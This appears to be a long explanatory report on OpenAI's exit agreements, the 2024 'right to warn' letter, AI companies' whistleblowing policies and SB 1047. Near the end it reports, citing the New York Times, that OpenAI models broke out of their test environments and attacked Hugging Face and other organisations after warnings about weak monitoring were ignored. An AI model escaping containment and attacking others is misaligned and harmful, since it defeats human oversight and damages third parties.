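Gizmodo read the documents as suggesting that Altman did know. I think they show a little less than that. The 60-day rule is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared. Altman could have signed this one without reading the rule or learning how the company used it. But the contract governed the equity of his whole staff, and he had signed it himself, including the clause he later said surprised him. Either he knew about the clause or he had not checked what he was signing. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked it to explain the contradiction.

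The claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity is a weak defence, because the threat could make people sign without ever being carried out. If nearly everyone signed and then kept quiet, OpenAI would have had almost nobody to punish. The claim may well be true, and no leaked document shows a completed cancellation.

### What OpenAI released, and what it kept

OpenAI told former employees in a memo on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether" they had signed the release, according to CNBC, which saw the memo. OpenAI also committed not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or non-solicitation clauses, which are promises not to lure away a company's staff. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork.

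The release excluded only former employees whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of former staff. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered. A senior person with a lawyer would have been better placed than a junior engineer to negotiate a mutual clause, so some of those still bound may have been among the best informed.

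Outsiders could not easily tell which former employees were free to criticise OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published after the memo, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to "warrant canaries", statements by companies that they have never received a secret order to hand over customers' data. If a company removes its statement, readers can guess that it has received such an order. Similarly, a former employee can say publicly that they are free to criticise OpenAI, and readers can't be sure about those who never do.

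| Restriction | Position after the May 2024 memo |
|---|---|
| Cancelling the vested units of people who did not sign | OpenAI promised never to do it |
| Non-disparagement clause | Lifted, unless mutual |
| Non-solicitation clause | OpenAI promised not to enforce it |
| Confidentiality of OpenAI's non-public information | Still in force |
| Secrecy about the release itself | Not mentioned in OpenAI's public statement |
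| Control over who may sell in a tender offer | Kept; OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024 |
| Right to buy back a former employee's units | Kept |

Staff had also signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined OpenAI, and the exit release left it fully in force. After the memo, a former researcher could say that OpenAI took safety too lightly, but would still risk breaching that agreement by publishing the internal test results that might persuade a sceptic.

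Former employees were more immediately worried about OpenAI's control over tender offers. In late May, one of them wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would exclude people from sales "under any circumstances", and whether it would force anyone to sell. CNBC (2024) reported in June that he did not yet feel safe from OpenAI using his vested equity to retaliate against him.

He had reason to ask, because CNBC found that in OpenAI's three tender offers up to then, former employees usually had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. They could also sell only up to $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. A spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked, but under the lower limit they could still raise at most a fifth as much money.

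OpenAI then backed down on share sales too. In June, it told equity holders that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported in December that the looser rules applied to that month's tender offer, and that earlier rules had penalised people who joined competitors.

Equal treatment was a company policy, however, and OpenAI announced no change to the clause that let it choose who could sell. That clause may have lapsed when the company restructured in October 2025. In practice, former employees still depend on OpenAI to sell their shares, because it was still running tender offers in 2026 while it considered whether to delay going public, as Calcalist reported.

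### What made OpenAI change course

Kwon told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before the scandal. But former employees heard nothing about a release from their promises until after Piper's first report. Whatever OpenAI was planning internally, it moved much faster once the agreements were public, issuing its statement about equity on the day of the first article and the release from non-disparagement within six days.

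The leaked documents probably led OpenAI to release former employees from existing non-disparagement clauses. After the first report, the company had promised only to leave people's equity alone and to change its paperwork. It announced the release on 22 May, the day Vox published the documents. By then, executives could no longer present the problem as one stray provision that they had never used, because anyone could read the emails in which OpenAI pressed people to sign.

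Bloomberg reported that current employees had also been raising concerns since the first article, and that some objected to tying non-disparagement to their shares. They had a personal interest in the agreements because they would receive the same exit papers when they left. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Six months earlier, almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave together.

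The documents and the meeting came on the same day, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They were also connected, since many employees learned about the agreements from the press. I suspect bad publicity worried OpenAI largely because its own staff were reading it.

The evidence that legal risk prompted the withdrawal is weaker. When a former employee brought in a lawyer, OpenAI switched from threatening cancellation to threatening exclusion from tender offers, which suggests that it doubted the first threat would hold up. But it kept applying pressure through the second threat. No regulator had publicly challenged the agreements by May, and the complaint to the US financial regulator became public only in July.

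This change took people willing to leak documents they had promised to keep secret, a reporter who could publish them, and at least one former employee who was free to speak on the record. No staff letter brought it about. The "right to warn" letter came less than two weeks after the memo, and its signatories asked all frontier AI companies for broader commitments.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

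Withdrawing the agreements did not settle whether they had been legal. Anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. On 1 July 2024 they followed it with a letter asking SEC chairman Gary Gensler for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July.

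Rule 21F-17(a) forbids any action that impedes a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. OpenAI's release may have violated this rule because departing employees waived money they might receive from an agency's case, even though the release expressly allowed them to talk to government agencies.

That money is a large part of why people report wrongdoing to the SEC. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the SEC collects, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Someone who has signed away this reward may report anyway, but has less reason to take the risk. Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage people from seeking "due compensation", in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate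 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

OpenAI could have replied that one passage in its release refers to money "from OpenAI", while the SEC pays whistleblower awards. But another passage is broader, covering any recovery from a claim that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf. A court or regulator would have had to decide whether either passage applied to SEC awards.

On 1 August, Senator Grassley wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, with a response due by 15 August.

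The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. That does not clear the company, since the SEC does not usually announce investigations or decisions not to investigate. The SEC's priorities may also have played a part. The law firm Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the SEC had become less active in enforcing this rule.

The SEC still enforces the rule in some cases. In May 2026 it penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff assist SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower money, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). OpenAI's old release had a similar structure, though its wording differed. The Foot Locker case therefore makes the whistleblowers' complaint look stronger than two years of public silence would suggest.

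Even a successful complaint would have had a limited effect, because the SEC can protect people who report possible breaches of securities law to it but has no general power to protect someone who tells a newspaper that an AI model is dangerous. Other laws now protect some people who raise concerns about AI safety.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024 it was publicly accused of asking some people to sign such clauses and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied in July on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had started removing them in June.

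McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these clauses to vested equity. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because people who refused OpenAI's release could lose years of earnings rather than just an extra severance payment. But a secret clause misleads the public in much the same way in either case, because nobody can tell that the silence was bought.

He also said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. As worded, this was narrower than OpenAI's release, which covered criticism of any kind, so a former Anthropic employee who wanted to complain about, say, how the company treated its staff had less assurance.

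### What former employees did afterwards

It is difficult to measure how much criticism the May 2024 release made possible. Much of the insider criticism that Fortune (2025) described a year later had little to do with the release. Leike had spoken out before the memo. Sutskever and Murati made their remarks in 2023, and these became public through the journalist Karen Hao.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company should not remove it. They were publicly opposing their former employer on a question worth billions of dollars to its investors. Under the old agreements, OpenAI might have called that disparagement and tried to take back their equity.

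Jacob Hilton, one of the twelve, had written in May 2024 that he signed his exit agreement only to keep his vested equity, and that OpenAI had since released him from the agreement. Kokotajlo also joined the brief, a right he had never given up.

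## What did the "right to warn" letter demand, and which demands were met?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked frontier AI companies to end non-disparagement clauses, let staff report concerns anonymously, support a culture of open criticism, and protect people who go public after other channels fail. They wanted staff to be able to warn others about dangerous AI without fear of punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since mostly dropped non-disparagement clauses, and both offer anonymous reporting. OpenAI still treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and no rival appears to have published a stronger promise to protect staff who go public.

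### Why whistleblower law seemed too narrow

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In 2024, almost no law said how much testing an AI model needed, so a researcher who learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale after rushed testing usually had no crime to report. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient for this reason.

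Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave a hypothetical example in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *OpenAI #8* (2024). OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules for testing its models for severe dangers. If commercial pressure left the staff who ran those tests too little time to finish, OpenAI would break a public promise but not a law. An employee who noticed could complain only to the company, because a confidentiality agreement barred them from telling anyone else.

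The signatories did not expect boards to fill this gap, writing that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough. OpenAI had the best-known structure of that kind, a nonprofit board that had tried to use its power over the chief executive seven months earlier and lost. Carroll Wainwright, a signatory who left OpenAI the same month the letter came out, said that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies.

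Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, organised the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. He had approached Kokotajlo after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Lessig compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. The main difficulty with the idea may be that some warnings would be mistaken.

### Who signed

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
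|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Some reports wrongly gave the impression that Anthropic's staff had joined in. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, wrote that the thirteen included current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. TechRepublic listed the same three companies. In fact, nobody then working at Anthropic signed. The only link was Neel Nanda, who had worked there before he moved to Google DeepMind. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, gave the correct split, as did VentureBeat, although its list of names left out Wainwright. (Ziegler and another signatory, William Saunders, have since joined Anthropic, which may confuse anyone who looks them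 up today.)

The mistake makes the letter look like an industry-wide protest, but eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee who signed by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and he signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every frontier AI company, not just OpenAI.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, presumably because they thought signing openly would harm them. They signed less than three weeks after OpenAI first promised to leave people's vested equity alone, which suggests that the promise had not reassured them much. The two anonymous former employees had no OpenAI jobs to lose, but they may still have owned equity or wanted to work with people there.

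We can't tell from the four signers' anonymity whether OpenAI would have punished them or how many colleagues agreed with them. OpenAI had about 770 staff in late 2023, so the four were about 0.5% of staff. Some of the others may have agreed but not trusted even an anonymous letter, while others may have thought the demands were a bad idea, as at least one colleague said publicly.

### The four principles

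The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by restricting equity the critic has already earned. Suppose a former engineer, relying only on published test results, says on a podcast that her old employer released a model too early. Under this principle, the company could not sue her for disparagement or exclude her from its next tender offer. The principle would not protect a complaint about her pay, because it covers only criticism related to risk.

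They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Say a tester learns that managers have allowed three days instead of two weeks to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. He could report this to all three without giving his name. "Verifiably" means that he could confirm for himself that the company can't trace the report. He would need the independent organisation most if the directors sided with management and no regulator had the power to act.

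The demand for a culture of open criticism also covered public statements, provided that staff protected trade secrets. For example, a current employee might post on X that her company's safety plan doesn't specify which test result would stop a release. Because the post would reveal nothing confidential, her manager should not hold it against her at her next review.

The last demand went further, because it covered confidential information. If the board, a regulator and outside experts all received the tester's report and did nothing, the company should not retaliate against him for then giving the test results to a journalist. The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public.

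This condition gave companies a reason to set up the anonymous process, since a channel that staff trusted could make leaks harder to justify. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler argued that the aim was a procedure people would actually use. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would create one unless it faced consequences for not doing so.

### Would a right to disclose destroy trust?

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in general but called the letter's version "obviously crazy". He thought it would allow safety staff to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that some of those disclosures could be dangerous. He would have accepted a narrower request that covered discussing risks without revealing confidential information.

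Achiam worried mainly that the letter would damage trust inside a laboratory. He wrote that staff had always been free to talk about the dangers of AI in public, and that their leaders had supported this as long as nobody shared company secrets. He argued that if safety researchers claimed a right to break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. They might then learn about a risky launch too late to change it, which would leave everyone worse off than before the letter.

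Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers only part of Achiam's objection, because colleagues could welcome someone who objects during a meeting and still fear that someone else would take their words to a newspaper.

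Staff may also have been less free to speak than Achiam believed. An employee may feel much freer to say that AI could kill everyone than to say that their own manager rushed a test. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that many researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of the companies beyond a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power, such as being less keen to collaborate with a critic. She also mentioned that researchers like to be seen as neutral experts.

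The signatories did not say who decides whether a risk is serious, or whether a reporting process is adequate or has failed. In practice, the employee would decide. AI experts disagree enormously about the danger. Sherry reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of advanced AI destroying humanity at 70 per cent, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed people with such fears as "doomers". Someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate could sincerely think that almost any launch of a frontier model justifies a warning, which someone who shares LeCun's view would consider just a leak.

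The letter accepted limits on disclosure, which is the signatories' best reply to the objection that they wanted permission to disclose anything at will. People who criticized a company publicly had to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property, and nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. A researcher could therefore reveal that a model had helped testers plan a biological attack and that the company released it anyway, but should not publish the testers' prompts or explain how the company trained the model.

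However, these limits are weakest for the disclosures that worried Achiam most. The signatories applied their trade-secret condition to open criticism, but for last-resort disclosures they ruled out only unnecessary disclosure of confidential information, and the employee would again have to judge what was unnecessary. A company may also consider the test result itself a secret. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy announcement that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures, and it cites US national security as a reason.

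An independent expert body could make some of these judgements for employees. AIWI already runs a small service like this, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. An employee can use it to find out whether a worry is reasonable, but it offers no protection if they then go public.

Mowshowitz liked most of the letter but thought the demand to protect leakers went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. In his view, someone who faces a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he wanted to limit those consequences, and thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm.

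This compromise depends on employees being willing to make large sacrifices. Kokotajlo risked equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, but most of his colleagues signed OpenAI's exit agreement. If companies can still fire people for warning the public, the public will probably hear fewer false alarms but also fewer accurate warnings.

### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI did not promise to follow the four principles when it responded to the letter. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to the company's anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not comment.

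The letter deserves little credit for progress on the demands that companies have come closest to meeting. OpenAI had opened its Integrity Line hotline in April 2024, and it released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in May. Anthropic began removing such clauses from its agreements on 1 June, three days before the letter came out. Askell also said that Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

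After the letter, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 people and organisations have joined, including Kokotajlo. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that nobody can assess a reporting system whose rules are secret, and that these rules contain no trade secrets. It asks companies to publish the policy first and then evidence of how well it works.

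Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published theirs. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Meta eight out of ten for making its policy easy to find in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The two groups probably have different standards for what counts as a published policy.

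#### OpenAI

OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. Staff can report concerns about AI safety anonymously through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. They can also go to a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations.

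But the policy gives staff less than the signatories wanted. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and decides whether a safety concern should go to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team may conclude that the right people are already handling the matter as a business decision. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30. These deadlines appear in its procedure for misconduct, but its procedure for safety concerns has none. The policy's definition of staff excludes former employees, whom the signatories had expressly included. An appendix protects them in the European Union, and OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that former employees elsewhere can use some of its reporting channels.

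OpenAI's position on leaks is almost the opposite of the signatories'. Its policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Only the EU appendix mentions protection for telling the media or civil society groups, because EU law requires it in some cases, such as when authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An OpenAI employee in the EU might therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks under the same policy.

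This makes some of the Future of Life Institute's scores look far too generous. In 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. The scores probably reflect the companies' own survey answers, which the institute published as *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). All three claimed "full" protection for staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail, and the question gave journalists as an example of outsiders. But OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies, and OpenAI and Google also said in the survey that their confidentiality clauses could restrict public disclosure. An employee who relied on these scores when contacting a reporter would be taking a serious risk.

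#### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks from AI. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously through an outside provider. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive. Neither is the independent expert body the signatories asked for. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

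Another problem with tying a reporting channel to a company's own safety rules is that the company can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. If Anthropic now continued where its earlier policy would have required a pause, an employee might no longer have a breach to report.

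Google told the Future of Life Institute that its staff can report anonymously, with technical measures to protect their identity. Google publishes its general code of conduct but not the internal policies that contain the details. AIWI notes that Google ranked in the bottom three in a study of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, though the study was not about AI safety.

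In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also accused Meta of "other suppression of dissent". xAI told the institute that its policy was private and that it allowed anonymous reports, but specified no technical measures to protect the people who make them.

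The table scores the companies only on what they have promised. "Claimed" means a company described a protection in the survey but has not published the relevant policy.

| Company | No non-disparagement clauses | Anonymous channel to board, regulator and independent experts | Open criticism | Protection for going public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly met; mutual clauses remain | Partly met; no independent expert body | Partly met; policy protects internal debate | Not met, except where EU law requires it |
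| Anthropic | Mostly met; will not enforce old clauses against safety concerns | Partly met; published channel covers only its scaling policy | Unclear | Claimed |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Claimed in part | Unclear | Claimed, but its confidentiality clauses may conflict |
| Meta | Not met | Partly met; no specific provision for AI safety | Not met | Not met |
| xAI | No evidence | Weak | No evidence | Not met; protects reports to regulators only |

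### How the policies work in practice

None of these companies regularly publishes how many concerns its staff report, how many it acts on, or what happens to the people who report them. Anthropic has, however, informally shared some information about the use of its system in a review with METR, and it has promised to monitor compliance with its policy. By comparison, slightly more than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published figures on whistleblowing cases, according to AIWI.

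The little evidence from staff is not encouraging. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. AIWI campaigns on this issue and has not said how many people took part, so its findings can't show how common such fears are. They fit Barnes's description of informal pressure, which is hard to prevent with any written policy.

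Reporting a concern internally may also expose employees to retaliation. Citing figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, AIWI reports that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised their concern internally, while 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. This doesn't prove that internal reporting causes retaliation, because employers can retaliate only against people they know about. But the risk explains why AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious, and why the signatories cared so much about anonymity.

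Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI, which came before the letter, shows what can happen without the protections it demanded. He worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he says he sent the board a memo about poor security after a major incident, for which the human resources department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not sent the memo. Mowshowitz, who summarised these claims in June 2024, had seen no response from OpenAI.

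OpenAI's current policy forbids such retaliation, and the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three researchers, fired in October 2026, dispute this. Bloomberg's source alleged that they had shared sensitive information with an outside group that evaluates AI, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026). The 2024 letter asked for staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with that kind of expertise. OpenAI's policy guarantees a right to report to government bodies, but not to an outside evaluator.

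A warning may achieve nothing even if it reaches the right people. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

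The two employees then described all this to The New York Times without permission to speak publicly, which could count as misconduct under OpenAI's policy. They had tried to raise the problem internally, their managers had not acted, and the danger had turned out to be real. The signatories wrote their last demand for cases much like this, although the two may not have tried a regulator or the formal hotline.

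None of the four principles would have required OpenAI's executives to do what the employees asked, or to explain a refusal to anyone outside the company. The signatories focused on making it safe to speak, perhaps because they expected public pressure to make executives act. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) says Reuters later found that staff had also taken other security concerns to executives and the board, including overly broad access to internal documents. OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work in August 2026, the month after its models attacked Hugging Face.

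## What did AI company staff gain by backing California's SB 1047?

More than a hundred current and former AI company employees publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Their clearest success came months earlier, after the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, when legislators extended the bill's whistleblower protections to employees who reported dangers even when no law had been broken.

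### What the bill required of developers

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put that computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence, so legislators were mostly writing rules for models not yet built.

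The rules concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, but could remove trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. Before release, it had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside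 auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to California's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. Developers could also owe damages on top of the penalty.

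### Whom could employees tell, and about what?

The bill protected reports to two state officials, the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner. It covered people who worked for a developer or its contractors, including company officers and unpaid advisers who dealt with the risk of critical harm. Its definition of who was covered did not mention former employees.

Someone making a report needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The second condition applied even to models too small to count as covered models.

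Suppose a contractor tests a small biology model for a company that also trains covered models. She finds that it gives real help with making a pathogen, but the company decides to release it anyway. The bill's safety rules don't forbid the release, because the model is too small. California's existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal conduct, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explains. Under SB 1047, she could have taken her results to the attorney general. The company could not have punished her or used a confidentiality agreement to stop her, and if it had tried, she could have sought a court order against it.

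The bill would still have let contracts restrict much other speech. It would not have given anyone a right to talk to a journalist. It also would not have outlawed the agreement OpenAI used to demand from departing staff, in which they promised never to criticise the company, because that agreement already let them speak to government agencies.

Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to anyone who used it. At least once a quarter, they had to share the reports with directors and officers not implicated in them. The two state officials could publish a complaint if they thought this served the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous information.

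| What the June 2024 signatories asked of companies | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risk | No agreements that block reports to two state officials; bans on public criticism untouched |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | An anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors; no independent expert body |
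| A culture of open criticism | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who go public when other channels fail | Nothing, though officials could publish a complaint |

The National Law Review judged that the bill "took notable steps" towards the signatories' concerns. That is fair about reports to the state, but the bill would have given them almost nothing on warnings to the public.

### How the June letter changed the bill

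The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its 18 June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It used the letter to argue for the bill, which it said would strengthen AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The committee got the letter's date wrong and credited it only to OpenAI staff.

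According to the committee's summary, the bill then protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the rules. The committee noted that Wiener had committed to keep working on the whistleblower provisions. By the end of August, they also protected employees who reported dangers that broke no law, which was the gap the signatories had complained about in June. The Markup reported that the expansion followed a recommendation from the committee. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements.

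Other events also contributed to the change. Vox had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements a month before the committee met, and Bauer-Kahan's explanation fits that story at least as well as the letter. Still, the new wording matches the signatories' specific complaint, and a legislative committee had quoted them at length while the text was still changing. There is no comparable evidence of influence for the letters that followed in August and September.

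### Saunders and Kokotajlo answer OpenAI

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, a week before the final votes. In a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter of national security and should be handled by federal agencies. He wrote that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understood these risks, they would spread that expertise too thin. He also thought the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He thought states could deal with narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

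Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because Kwon objected to letting state bodies enforce the safety protocols. But he never claimed the required tests were impossible or too expensive, and he did not mention whistleblowers.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, answered the next day. Kokotajlo had left without signing the company's exit agreement. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they accused OpenAI of inconsistency. The company had already promised the White House and an international meeting in Seoul that it would do most of what the bill required. The bill would make OpenAI show the public that it was keeping those promises and hold it accountable if it wasn't. They argued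 that opposing such light rules raised doubts about how strong the promises were, especially since Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation.

A company can sincerely intend to do something and still not want a law that requires it, because a law brings auditors and lawsuits and makes it harder to change course. This defence would not have reassured Saunders and Kokotajlo, who worried that OpenAI would change course when a promise became inconvenient.

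They also answered Kwon's other points. Congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and any federal law they did pass could override California's. OpenAI had also predicted that developers would leave the European Union because of its AI Act, but they had stayed. Moving out of California would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to everyone who did business there.

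One of their examples of a broken promise was the early release of GPT-4 in India, which they said violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft had deployed the model to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

The episode is evidence that a company may ignore its own procedures, but it is doubtful that this bill would have caught it doing so. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used only about a tenth of the computing power needed to count as covered, so the bill's safety rules would not have applied to GPT-4. Employees could have reported the model as an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the committee thought it unlikely that the model could cause such harm.

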